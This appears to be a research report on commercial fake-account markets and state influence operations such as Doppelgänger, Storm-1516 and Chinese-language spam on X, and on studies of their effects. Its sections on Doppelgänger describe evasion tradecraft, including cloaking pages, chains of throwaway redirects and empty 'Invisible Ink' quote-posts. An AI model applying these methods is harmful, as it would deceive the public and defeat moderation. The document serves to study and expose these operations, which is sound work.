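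In 2025 the centre found that a finished account cost on average around one euro cent on Instagram or X, 7 to 12 cents on Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Bluesky, and 72 cents on VKontakte. The Instagram and X prices are well below the Cambridge average for verification alone. The centre does not explain how this is possible, but sellers may use the cheapest phone numbers or register some accounts by email. Facebook accounts were still on sale for about nine cents, so blocking one team's script does not close the market. Accounts already set up to run advertisements cost more, especially on YouTube.

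### What €252 bought

Between September and November 2025, the centre's researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 of their own fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube, VKontakte and Bluesky. They then ordered engagement for the posts from ten commercial providers and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered it.

For €252 they received 99,045 units of engagement: 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views. That is about a quarter of a euro cent per unit, almost the same as in 2024, when the centre paid €58 for 24,258 units. But comments are the most expensive kind of engagement, and their share of the order rose from 5% to 18%, so the average price would have gone up if the price of each kind had held steady.

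The spending figures are uncertain because the centre reports them inconsistently. In the body of its report, the centre says it spent the €252 on these 126 posts, but in the summary it says the money went on a separate test of advertisements. The body gives the cost of that second test as €130 for the advertisements and €121 for fake comments on them, a total of €251. The two tests also have nearly identical comment totals, 17,553 and 17,442, so a figure from one may have been copied into the other by mistake. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which examined the payments for the centre, counted ten cryptocurrency transfers worth about $230, or roughly €200. If that was the whole cost of the main test, each unit cost a fifth of a cent.

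This average covers a wide range of prices. In 2025, €10 bought 156,000 fake views on X, or about six cents per thousand. Comments take more work, and in 2022 €10 bought only about 200, or five cents each.

The advertising test may matter more for persuasion, because the platform itself was distributing the advertisements to its users, whereas fake views only raise a counter. Advertisements run from purchased accounts received 206,234 views for €130, or 63 cents per thousand, which is ten times the price of fake views on X. After three days, Instagram had let through more than three times the number of fake comments ordered for these advertisements, while X had let through about a quarter, YouTube about a fifth, Facebook under 1% and TikTok none.

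Providers found the work harder than in 2024, when they delivered about 96% of the ordered engagement within three days. A year later, they delivered 76.5% in the same time.

### Removing the account and leaving the likes

The researchers counted the surviving engagement after four weeks and checked which of the accounts still existed after five. The 2024 column below comes from the previous edition, which checked accounts after four weeks.

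| Platform | Accounts removed, 2024 | Accounts removed, 2025 | Fake engagement still up, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 2% | 96% | 70% |
| X | 50% | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 2% | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | not tested | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 25% | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 10% | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 3% | 4% | 68% |

The centre reports that platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts on average, up from 13% in 2024. The 50.4% is an unweighted average of the seven platforms' rates, so the share of all 30,011 accounts removed may differ. The 13% is probably an error, since the 2024 edition gave 15%, and dividing the sum of the six platforms' rates by seven gives 13%. Much of the rise also came from VKontakte, whose rate went from 2% to 96% in a year. The centre thinks this could be part of a wider tightening of digital control. For the five other platforms tested in both years, the average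 rose from 18% to 40%, which is still a large improvement, even allowing for the extra week.

Two of the 2025 figures conflict with other parts of the same report. X removed about half of the fake accounts according to the summary, but 82% according to the body. On TikTok, 83% of engagement remained according to the text, but 68% according to the table.

Deleting a fake account does not necessarily remove the engagement it produced. VKontakte removed nearly all the fake accounts, yet 70% of the engagement stayed up. Bluesky removed more than half of its fake accounts, but the purchased totals did not fall at all. Customers still get the likes they paid for if the post continues to display them after the accounts are gone. On TikTok, almost every account survived, but between a sixth and a third of the engagement disappeared. A platform can cancel a like without closing the account that gave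 it. The account and engagement figures may also cover different accounts, because in 2024 the centre could trace only the commenters on TikTok and YouTube, not the accounts that supplied likes or views.

Removing fake engagement raises its effective price for buyers. On X, where 43% of the engagement survives, each surviving unit costs 2.3 times the purchase price. On Facebook, the figure is about 1.3 times.

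Reporting the accounts achieved little. The researchers reported a sample after five weeks. Five days later, Facebook had removed nearly a quarter of the reported accounts on its platform, the highest share among the seven platforms, while X had removed 2.5%. X had already caught most of the fakes, so those left to report were presumably the hardest for its systems to detect. TikTok removed the fake engagement from the posts the researchers showed it but did not remove the rest.

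All these rates are for cheap fake accounts that like and comment in bulk. In the same report, Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection, describes newer accounts that use AI to write fitting replies to posts by journalists and influencers. The experiment did not test whether platforms catch these newer accounts.

### Who buys

In 2019 NATO StratCom COE estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement was for commercial purposes, although it also found fake engagement on 721 political pages and 52 official government pages. In 2024 and 2025 the accounts it tracked were still mostly promoting cryptocurrency, shops, personal blogs and similar content.

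Scammers are a large part of the market for verifications. Users of the Latvian service posed as buyers of second-hand goods or as their victims' sons and daughters writing from a new phone. Police have identified about 3,200 victims, who lost nearly €5 million. That is about ten cents for each of the 50 million accounts, roughly the price of a cheap verification, so either most of the accounts had other uses or most of the victims are still unknown. *Ahmedabad Cyber Police bust ‘Boss Scam’ ring* (Singh, 2026) reports that police in India accuse a SIM card salesman of activating numbers in customers' names without their knowledge. They say he sold about 21,000 codes for shopping and gaming sites at around 100 rupees each, and WhatsApp codes at about 250 rupees. An international operation against West African scam networks in October 2026 removed more than 3.7 million fraudulent accounts in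 about a week, according to IANS's *US-led scam crackdown removes 3.7 million social media accounts* (2026).

Networks of fake accounts run for profit also post about politics, because political posts attract clicks. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 49 deceptive networks that Meta had removed, 36 of which were run for profit. The study included only networks that had posted at least some political material, but it didn't require them to have posted much. Politics and social issues made up 32% of the for-profit networks' Facebook posts.

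Rented accounts have also promoted a wider range of political causes over time. In the 2024 edition of its experiment, the centre followed 6,632 of them and found about 17 political topics on X, four on VKontakte, three on TikTok and one on Facebook. In 2025 the accounts also promoted China's military strength on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok, and hundreds of them followed Facebook pages that presented themselves as Chinese news sources. Instagram was the only platform where the centre found no political use.

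This is weaker evidence of political customers than it looks, because operators also make accounts follow and like popular pages to seem real, so some of the activity may be unpaid. The timing of payments is a second clue. One provider, probably run from Russia, received about $265,000 through a single cryptocurrency address in a little over two years. Its income was very high in 2024, when many countries held elections, and fell sharply afterwards. But the payment records don't show what its customers ordered, and the Latvian analysts could trace only four of their ten test payments to a provider.

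### What a higher verification price would change

The 30,011 accounts in the experiment delivered an average of 3.3 units each, earning about 0.8 cents per account. If phone verification costs ten cents, an account has to fill about a dozen such orders to cover that cost. At one euro, it would have to fill about 120 before the platform deleted it. More expensive phone numbers and faster removal therefore reinforce each other, and a business that sells likes for fractions of a cent can't absorb much of either.

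A political campaign has a different budget. Its cost is roughly:

cost = accounts running × times each is bought × (verification price + other costs per account)

An operator who keeps 1,000 accounts running for a year and replaces them all every five weeks has to buy about 10,000. Verifying them costs $1,000 at the British price of $0.10 each and $49,300 at the Japanese price of $4.93. If preparing and running each account costs another dollar, the British total is $11,000, and doubling the verification price raises it by only 9%. The total at Japanese prices is more than five times the British total.

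Even $59,300 is a small sum for a government, and on most platforms an operator would not have to pay it. Someone who wants to reach Japanese readers on Facebook, for example, can register accounts with British numbers. A country's SIM rules therefore mainly protect its users on apps that display the phone number. Prices on those apps rise before elections, but too little to deter anyone. A 15% rise on WhatsApp adds about $150 to the price of 1,000 accounts. The increases are more useful as a warning to election officials.

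## How state-run operations spread their material

Governments can buy fake accounts as cheaply as scammers can, but a new account has no followers, so its owner needs another way to reach readers. Russia's Doppelgänger operation hides links to forged news articles in replies to popular posts. Storm-1516, also Russian, passes invented stories from one outlet to the next until real people repeat them. On X, spam in Chinese has buried posts about protests, although investigators disagree about whether the Chinese government was behind it.

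### Doppelgänger's cloned news sites

The Doppelgänger operation publishes false articles on websites that look like those of real news outlets. The US Department of Justice attributes it to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, acting at the direction of Russia's presidential administration. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by Alethea, a company that tracks influence operations, describes a new wave of the operation that began on 7 October 2026, ahead of the US midterms, an Israeli election and France's 2027 presidential race.

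The operators had registered three web addresses in May 2025 for copies of Walla!, an Israeli news site, and the French publications Le Parisien and Le Point. They held these sites in reserve for 17 months. In September 2026 they created more than 50 seed accounts on X that posed as Israelis or French voters, mostly under Western women's names. Each posted once, in one of three waves between 7 and 9 October. One supposed Israeli claimed to keep a bag packed by the door, ready to flee the country.

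Many of the posts linked indirectly to the cloned sites. A click led first to a throwaway web address, then to a cloaking page, then to a redirect server, and finally to the fake article. The cloaking page can show moderators something harmless while letting the intended readers through. If X blocks a throwaway address, the operators can point another one at the same site. Alethea counted 16 throwaway addresses leading to the three clones. One article on the fake Walla! claimed that 19 Democratic senators wanted sanctions over Israeli settlement building. The French clones blamed President Macron's spending on defence and Ukraine for cuts at home.

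More than 1,000 other accounts, nearly all without a profile picture, distributed the seed posts. They replied to popular posts, such as those by politicians or sports accounts, by quoting a seed post without adding any text. People scrolling through the replies see the embedded seed post, but tools that search for keywords tend to miss it because the replies contain no text of their own. Alethea, which first documented this technique in 2024, calls it "Invisible Ink".

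The amplifiers posted quite slowly. Each produced a quote-post about once every 14 minutes, so 1,000 of them would produce about 71 a minute. Alethea measured about 80 a minute, which implies slightly more accounts:

80 quote-posts per minute × 14 minutes = 1,120 accounts

That rate was for 15 French seed posts five hours after they appeared, so each received a new quote-post about every 11 seconds. Alethea estimates that the three waves produced at least 150,000 quote-posts. At 80 a minute, that would take about 31 hours, spread over three days, and each account would have posted about 134 times, or 45 times a day. NPR's *Twitter bots surfaced during Chinese protests. Who's behind them remains a mystery* (2022) reports that researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, have suggested that more than 72 posts a day is bot-like.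 A filter set at that threshold could have missed most of the amplifiers.

X suspended many of the accounts quickly. By 10 October only about 38,000 of the quote-posts were still visible, and Alethea found that few real users had engaged with the seed posts. But the suspensions did not affect the websites the accounts linked to. Google had already indexed the fake articles, so people and chatbots searching the web could still find them.

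### How Storm-1516 launders a story

Storm-1516 relies more on real people than on fake accounts. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who study influence operations at Clemson University, identified it in late 2023, and Microsoft later named it. It uses narrative laundering, which *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) divides into three stages. Placement is the first publication of the false story. Layering moves the story to sources that look more credible. Integration is the stage at which credible sources and many real users spread it. In 1983, the KGB used much the same method to spread the claim that the United States had created the AIDS virus. It planted a letter making the claim in an Indian newspaper it had founded, then cited the newspaper as a source.

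On 30 September 2023 a YouTube account with no other videos posted a clip of a woman who said she had been an intern at Cartier in New York. She claimed that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent $1.1 million there and gotten her fired. She briefly showed a receipt. On 2 October a news site in Burkina Faso reported the story. At least four other African sites followed within hours, with the video as their only evidence. One was the Nigerian newspaper The Nation, whose website listed the article under "sponsored content". This suggests that somebody paid to place it, but readers who arrived from social media would not have seen the label.

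The next day an X account called Woke Martin posted The Nation's story about a dozen times in replies to right-wing influencers. All 306 of its followers were empty profiles. One of the influencers, Lord Bebo, shared the story a day later and received almost 750,000 views. More than three dozen Russian outlets then ran it and cited The Nation, so a story that had probably begun in Russia was reported there as foreign news. On 7 October the Italian news site Open revealed that the woman was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg. English-speaking users of X nevertheless shared the story well over 20,000 times.

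The operation had more trouble with credible Western news outlets, some of which were already debunking the story by 5 October. One American-looking site, DC Weekly, did publish it. The site presented itself as a Washington newspaper with 17 writers, but Linvill and Warren concluded that none appeared to be genuine. It used a photograph of a real writer, Judy Batalion, for the supposed author of its Cartier story. Building a fake outlet lets an operation imitate integration when real news outlets won't publish its story.

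A year later, influencers played a larger part. In *Ukraine*, Linvill and Warren (2025) traced a video, which they believe Storm-1516 made, of men in Ukrainian uniforms shooting and burning a mannequin dressed in a Trump T-shirt. A newly created account posted it on a Russian-language channel on Discord, a chat platform, in late October 2024. It then appeared on a fake Telegram channel, on the account of a Ukrainian separatist politician, and on Pravda En, part of a large pro-Kremlin network of news sites. After the US election, the pro-Russian account Lord Bebo shared it on X, where it received almost 100,000 views. Twenty-six minutes later another pro-Russian account, OCanonist, posted it and reached 12.4 million users within about a day.

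Linvill and Warren believe that Lord Bebo belongs to a network of influencers connected to the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation grew out of the network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who also financed the Internet Research Agency, and they say it has worked to recruit foreigners willing to spread Russian falsehoods. In 2023 they described the same account as one of the influencers that Woke Martin targeted. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an influencer is working for an operation or just likes its stories, and their 2025 article gives no evidence that Lord Bebo was paid.

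Bloomberg counted more than 190 invented stories from Storm-1516 since August 2023, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*. An X account called Johnny Midnight, with more than 630,000 followers, had published almost 60 of them. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then restored it a week later without explanation. Storm-1516 produced stories twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier. More than 25 of its recent stories concerned Armenia, which was about to hold an election.

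JD Vance, then a senator, repeated a false claim that associates of President Zelensky had bought two yachts with stolen military aid. Once a story has spread this far, removing the account that started it has little effect. WWNO's *X takes down accounts associated with Russian influence operation group* (2024) reported that before the 2024 US election, X suspended accounts linked to Russia that had posted fake videos about voting, but two of three such videos had already circulated widely and remained on the site.

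### Burying Chinese-language searches on X

Flooding means posting so much irrelevant material that people can't find what they are looking for, so the posts don't need to persuade anyone. Many Chinese users read X, formerly Twitter, through a VPN because it carries news that platforms at home censor. In November 2022 an apartment fire in Urumqi killed ten people, and protests against China's Covid restrictions spread across the country. Users who searched the site for the Chinese names of large cities found page after page of escort advertisements. Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China* cites an analysis which found that suspected spam at one point made up more than 95% of the latest results for "Beijing".

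Search results are easy to flood when the newest posts appear first. An account needs no followers or likes to reach the top. It only has to keep mentioning the city, which software can do all day.

According to the news site Domino Theory, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, accused the Chinese government in late January 2026 of flooding search results "with porn whenever there is political unrest". Replying to users' complaints, he wrote that the government had 5 to 10 million accounts that had registered before he tightened sign-up. That is a large number, but far smaller than the 800 million accounts X suspended in 2024. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* points out that X published no data, did not identify the accounts and did not explain how it had arrived at the number.

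Outside researchers have found more evidence of ordinary advertising. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) examined searches for "Australia" in Chinese on a day in May 2024 when news broke about a Chinese spy there. The results were full of spam, but the links led to what looked like working gambling sites. No account advertised both betting and sex, as one would expect if the accounts belonged to separate businesses. A Telegram channel was also selling software that posts advertisements under chosen keywords, and promoted it during the European football championship. DFRLab concluded that the Chinese government probably did not run the bots, and that those in 2022 had buried the protest posts by coincidence.

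NPR's own analysis of the 2022 protests was less conclusive. It found more than 3,500 accounts that posted over 72 times a day and mentioned China's three largest cities. Their number rose as the protests spread, peaked on 28 November and fell in December. A government campaign could have produced this pattern, but so could advertisers chasing busy search terms. Accounts advertising escorts were already the largest group in the search results before the fire that set off the protests. Some of the spam came from accounts that had been dormant for years, which is a known sign of Chinese state operations, but commercial dealers also stock old accounts.

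The flooding is therefore well documented, but the government's role in it is not. Bier may have seen login records that outsiders can't see, and his claim would be much stronger if X published them. The flooding has the same effect on people trying to follow a protest whether or not the government is behind it.

State involvement is more likely when bots harass particular people. In 2024 a bot network sent death threats and degrading cartoons to Vicky Xu, a journalist who had investigated forced labour in Xinjiang. DFRLab considers state backing likely because China has targeted her before. Several of the bots posted a link to a Chinese account vendor, apparently by mistake. If the state did run this campaign, it bought accounts from the same dealers as spammers and scammers, so the origin of an account does not show whether a state, a spammer or a scammer is using it.

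Linvill also thinks China has had more success at silencing people than at persuading them. He was commenting on Spamouflage, a long-running network linked to China. Tang (2026), in *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*, reported that the network's accounts posed as American voters before the 2026 midterms. Linvill called the network "famously bad" at imitating real Americans but said it often attacks members of the Chinese diaspora.

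### How investigators attribute an operation

*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence of who is behind an operation into three kinds. Technical evidence includes web registrations, IP addresses and payments. Behavioural evidence concerns the methods an operation uses, which investigators compare with those of earlier operations. Contextual evidence covers the content and timing of the material and who stands to gain from it.

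The October wave of Doppelgänger had all three. Someone registered the two French web addresses seven seconds apart and the Israeli one 90 minutes later, so a single operator probably set up all of them. The empty quote-posts matched the methods Doppelgänger used in 2024, and it had cloned the same three publications before. The articles repeated themes that suit Russia, such as the cost to Europe of losing cheap Russian gas.

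Each of these clues has a weakness. The registration times don't identify who registered the sites. Others can copy a published technique, and commercial vendors sell parts of the method, including the bulk accounts and the cloaked links. Many people with no connection to the Kremlin also criticise Macron. Most of the amplifier accounts carried labels that placed them in Turkey, but Alethea discounted the labels because users can disguise where they connect from and the fake articles attacked Turkey.

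Leaked internal files from the Social Design Agency strengthened the case. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency analysed the files, which show that Israel and France were standing targets of the company. They connect the company to this kind of work but don't prove that it ran this wave. Alethea has high confidence in its conclusion because all the evidence points to the same operator, and a coincidence or an imitation is unlikely to match on every point.

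Investigators can also be confident about one part of an attribution and unsure about another. Smith and colleagues distinguish attributions that identify only the country an operation was staged from, identify an organisation, connect that organisation to a government, or name the people involved and the authority they worked under. They also grade the government's role, from encouraging an operation to coordinating it. In one of their own cases, a campaign about corruption, they had high confidence that Russia's role was somewhere between shaping the campaign and coordinating it.

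In the case of Storm-1516, the evidence can become harder to check at each step. Linvill and Warren found in publicly available data that DC Weekly's web address pointed in 2021 to a server that also hosted the personal websites of John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer who had fled to Russia. An early registration record named a "Mark Dugan" as the owner of the address. Meduza reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, paid for Storm-1516's servers. Western officials also believe the GRU backs the operation. Both may well be right, but they have evidence the public can't see, and Ukraine is at war with Russia.

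Outsiders lack the platforms' login data, but they can follow an operation from one platform to another. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes how the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she worked, used to check platforms' findings against their data. The extra evidence supported a platform's account of a network in some cases but not others.

That kind of checking has become rarer. DiResta says political pressure led to the Observatory's closure. The US government has also cut many of its own staff who tracked foreign operations, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026). In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy, but it did not explain what the rest were doing. Some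 politicians then spoke as if all 200,000 had been stirring up opposition to American data centres.

People outside the field also attribute accounts to states on much weaker evidence. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian bots that supported Donald Trump, Germany's AfD and Britain's Reform UK, and six of these posts drew 6.3 million views. The chart they cited most often showed a fall in Yandex's automated web traffic, most of which comes from its search engine's crawler. Graphika checked the accounts themselves in *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*. Accounts in AfD communities published 40,365 posts on the Sunday in question, 4% fewer than a week earlier, and changes of up to 38% were normal.

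### Other governments and their contractors

According to Cluley, an X executive told British MPs in 2026 that Russia was the platform's most active state manipulator, followed by Iran and China. Shortly before the 2022 US midterms, Twitter gave researchers data on six networks that had targeted the vote, three of which it had linked to Iran. DiResta recalls that a few Iranian accounts also appeared on Reddit, where they endorsed left-wing candidates in less prominent races.

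Many other countries appear in the platforms' records. Twitter's removals in September 2019 covered accounts from the United Arab Emirates, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Ecuador and China, according to WRVO (2019). Six of the Saudi accounts had links to state-run media but posed as independent news outlets, Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported. In April 2026 Google closed 110 YouTube channels linked to Chile and 13 linked to Argentina that had taken sides in Colombia's presidential election, according to its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026). Google does not accuse either government, so a political party or a private backer could have commissioned the channels.

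Governments often hire companies such as the Social Design Agency to do this work, which makes the governments' role harder to prove. Google's *TAG Bulletin* (2025) lists 382 YouTube channels that Google closed in July 2025 and linked to a Russian consulting firm. According to DiResta, OpenAI traced the campaign against American data centres, which it exposed in June 2026, to a private Chinese technology company whose clients included provincial-level governments. A contractor may use the same staff and accounts for several clients, so identifying the company does not always reveal who ordered a campaign.

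Democratic governments have run covert operations too. The US military's campaign in the Philippines to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine is the clearest case because American officials have acknowledged it. The Stanford Internet Observatory investigated other covert operations run by contractors linked to the Pentagon. American companies and Western governments publish many of the best-known attributions, so the public record may understate what the United States and its allies do.

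On 14 October 2026, X announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to Iran, China and Russia ahead of the US midterms. The accounts had posted and amplified content about candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum", but X did not say how many came from each country (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). X suspends that many accounts for manipulation and spam about every nine minutes, at the rate it reported for 2024. It has not said whether the 13,000 include the accounts that amplified Doppelgänger. If so, those would make up less than a tenth of the total.

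## What bots and state operations do to online discussion

Fake accounts and state operations could damage online discussion by changing what people believe, changing which subjects they discuss, making an opinion look more popular than it is, or leaving users unsure whether they are talking to real people. Two studies of Russia's Internet Research Agency found no sign that its tweets changed Americans' opinions. A 2026 study found that invented Russian stories about President Zelensky did change what people discussed. Each story accounted for an average of about 8% of the posts about him on X for a week. There is less evidence on the other two effects.

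### Did the Internet Research Agency change anyone's mind?

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, estimated that about 32 million American users could have seen at least one of the agency's tweets in the eight months before the 2016 presidential election.

They looked for an effect in a panel of 1,496 Americans who had shared their Twitter names with the polling firm YouGov. Panel members answered questions about politics in April 2016 and again just before the election, then reported afterwards whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts from the accounts the panel members followed and picked out those from accounts Twitter had linked to the agency.

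About 15 people, or 1% of the panel, had 70% of the Russian tweets in their feeds, and a tenth of the panel had 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the tweets mostly reached people already likely to vote for Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. By election day, 75% to 80% of the foreign posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed.

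Panel members gave their positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also placed Trump and Hillary Clinton on the same scales, which showed how far apart they thought the candidates were. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between the number of Russian tweets in someone's feed and changes in either measure. A study can find no relationship simply because it is too small, so they also calculated how large an effect they could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally regard as small.

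They estimated that the tweets changed Trump's support in the panel by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78. Only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so a shift of 0.78 points among users would be about 0.16 points across the electorate. Each voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would change by about 0.33 points. That is more than Trump's 0.2-point margin in Michigan but less than his margins in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin (0.77 points in Wisconsin), and Clinton needed all three states to win.

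The researchers could see which tweets entered a person's feed but not which ones the person read. People also choose whom to follow, so those who received many Russian tweets may have differed from the others in ways the surveys did not capture. The estimates depend heavily on a small group of committed Republicans, and the same tweets might have had more effect on undecided voters. The study doesn't cover Facebook, Instagram or the hacking of Democratic emails.

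*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) also found no effect, but its evidence is weaker. The study combined surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October and November 2017 with private Twitter data on 4,256 of the agency's accounts. About 19% of the respondents had interacted with one of these accounts, but the main comparison was between just 44 people who first did so between the two surveys and 1,106 who had not. A simple comparison of groups that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a small effect. Analyses that included more of the exposed people also found no effect.

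None of the six outcomes changed significantly, including respondents' feelings about the other party, how liberal or conservative they were, and which political accounts they followed. Respondents who mostly followed politicians and commentators from their own side were the most likely to have interacted with the Russian accounts, which may explain why contact did not make them more partisan.

*Analyzing Twitter Users’ Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) objects that strong partisans are hard to sway, and instead examines everyone the agency contacted on Twitter. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* describes a working paper that found changes in how often contacted users tweeted and in the tone of their tweets. The working paper treats these changes as correlations. People may tweet more, and more angrily, as an election approaches, whether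 or not a Russian account has contacted them.

### How invented stories changed the subject

Bail said his study did not examine whether trolls affect public trust or the news cycle (PsyPost, 2019). *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) examines whether a state operation can influence what people talk about, using the case of Storm-1516, a Russian operation that passes invented stories through influencers until real people repeat them.

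Between July 2023 and December 2024, the operation released 11 stories claiming that Zelensky or his wife had bought luxuries such as yachts, a French vineyard and a Bugatti. The stories contained words that hardly anyone had previously used about the couple. For example, people did not mention Cartier and Zelensky together before the Cartier story, and it was difficult to discuss that story without using the word "Cartier". The researchers could therefore measure each story's spread by counting the posts that mentioned both Zelensky and its distinctive words.

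For each story, they calculated the share of posts about the Zelenskys that contained its keywords, from four weeks before its release to four weeks after the first week. They then estimated the average increase over the 11 stories:

share in a given week = average share before release + increase in that week + error

They did the same for Google searches worldwide. To find out whether the stories had increased talk of corruption or merely replaced other accusations, they had a language model, GPT-4o mini, classify 40,000 randomly chosen posts about the couple. The table shows the changes that the study could distinguish from zero, in percentage points from the earlier average.

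| Period | Posts on X with the story's keywords | Posts on X alleging corruption | Google searches with the story's keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks before release | under 0.1% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| First week | +7.6 | +6.8 | +5.3 |
| Second week | +0.9 | no clear change | +2.5 |
| Third week | no clear change | no clear change | +0.8 |
| Fourth and fifth weeks | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

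The share of posts on X rose after all 11 stories, in some cases to 10% or 20%. Defense One (2024) reported that one invented story about Zelenska's use of Western aid drew 52,732 posts in a week, or 10.6% of the conversation about the couple. The averages are imprecise because they cover only 11 stories. Based on their standard errors, the first-week increase was roughly 4 to 11 points on X and 1 to 10 points on Google.

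Talk of corruption increased almost as much as talk of the stories, so the stories did not simply replace other accusations. The language model missed about 42% of the posts that human coders labeled as alleging corruption, so the 10.2% is only a rough baseline. The increase is more reliable if the model made similar mistakes before and after each release.

Fact-checkers debunked nearly every story, often quickly, but few people shared their corrections. Only 0.3% of the sampled posts challenged the corruption claims, while 10.3% supported them.

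Each increase was brief. Eleven weeks with an extra 6.8 points raise the average over the whole 78-week period by only about one point:

6.8 × 11 / 78 = 0.96

Warren and colleagues suggest that the full campaign may have had a more lasting effect. Storm-1516 released at least 65 known stories in the period, almost one a week. They argue that if the others did as well as these 11, the operation had a sustained influence on 7% to 10% of the discussion of its chosen topics. But the stories covered many topics, and only 21 targeted the Zelenskys, so even on that subject a new story appeared in about one week in four. Researchers are also more likely to discover stories that spread, so the average known story may have been more successful than the average story the operation produced.

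The study compares the weeks before and after each release but doesn't track a similar topic that Storm-1516 did not target, so another event in the same week could have contributed to the changes. Such an event is unlikely to explain a sudden interest in Zelensky and Bugattis. It is a greater concern for the broader measure of corruption talk, which also rose sharply at times when Storm-1516 had released nothing.

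Neither the keyword counts nor the Google searches measure how many people believed a story. The counts include posts that mocked or questioned it, and someone who searches for it may be checking whether it is true.

Fake accounts may also have written some of the posts. Warren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the fifth of users with the fewest followers, and the effects were similar or larger. Viginum, a French government unit that tracks foreign influence operations, examined 77 Storm-1516 stories and found that paid influencers did most of the early spreading, with no widespread use of bot networks. The increase in Google searches also suggests that real people took an interest. The study is therefore good evidence that a state operation can change the conversation, but not that bots caused the change.

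### Is persuasion the wrong measure?

Researchers who find small effects had good reason to expect them. Bail and colleagues cite a review that concluded political campaigning has an average effect of zero on American voters. If professional campaigners with large budgets struggle to change votes, an anonymous account run from St Petersburg probably would too.

Warren and colleagues accept the null results but think they apply only to a narrow question. Comparing people who received a message with people who did not can miss the message's indirect effects. Suppose an invented story makes those who see the original post three points more hostile to Zelensky, and makes everyone else two points more hostile because they hear about it from friends. The comparison would show a difference of only one point. Eady and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting retweets as exposure, but they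 could not detect when someone repeated a Russian claim in their own words.

The other argument is that an operation may not need to change beliefs to have an effect. In Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026), Linvill says that Storm-1516 is trying to change what people talk about, which can mislead policymakers about what the public believes. Twitter research that Warren and colleagues cite offers some support for this. It found that legislators were more likely to follow the public's choice of issues than to lead it, and that they paid particular attention to their own supporters.

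The study also gives the example of Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, who linked to the invented yacht story while attacking aid to Ukraine. But Greene had opposed the aid long before the story appeared. To show that the operation affected policy, researchers would need evidence that the extra discussion changed a politician's position, and the study provides none.

The 8% share is also hard to judge. Eady and colleagues could compare Russian tweets with those from news media and politicians, but the Storm-1516 study has no figure for how much of the conversation a true story about Zelensky usually takes up. Linvill says any marketing company would celebrate such a share. If ordinary scandals often reach 8% for a week, the operation drew about as much attention as ordinary reporting on a scandal does.

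The right measure of an influence operation depends on the claim being tested. The evidence from Twitter is against the claim that Russian tweets decided the 2016 election, which is a claim about votes. If the question is whether Storm-1516 can get many people talking about something that never happened, there is good evidence that it can, at least on X. The operations studied also used different methods, since the Internet Research Agency ran its own false personas, while Storm-1516 pays influencers who already have an audience. A weak result for the Internet Research Agency therefore does not show that Storm-1516 fails to persuade.

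### False signs of popularity

Readers use likes, shares and follower counts to judge what other people think, and platforms use them to help decide which posts to show. In an interview with Georgetown's McCourt School, DiResta said that fake engagement makes a position seem more popular than it is and can crowd out real discussion.

A fake upvote can lead readers to add real ones. For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen new comments on a news-sharing site a single fake upvote. Compared with comments left alone, these were 32% more likely to get an upvote from the next reader, and their final scores were 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other readers corrected them. One extra vote probably matters less on a post that already has thousands, and a vote doesn't show that the reader changed an opinion.

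The effect on ranking is clearest where the rule is simple, as when Chinese-language spam flooded X's newest-first search results. In feeds that rank posts by predicted interest, outsiders can rarely tell how much weight the platform gives to engagement from accounts it suspects.

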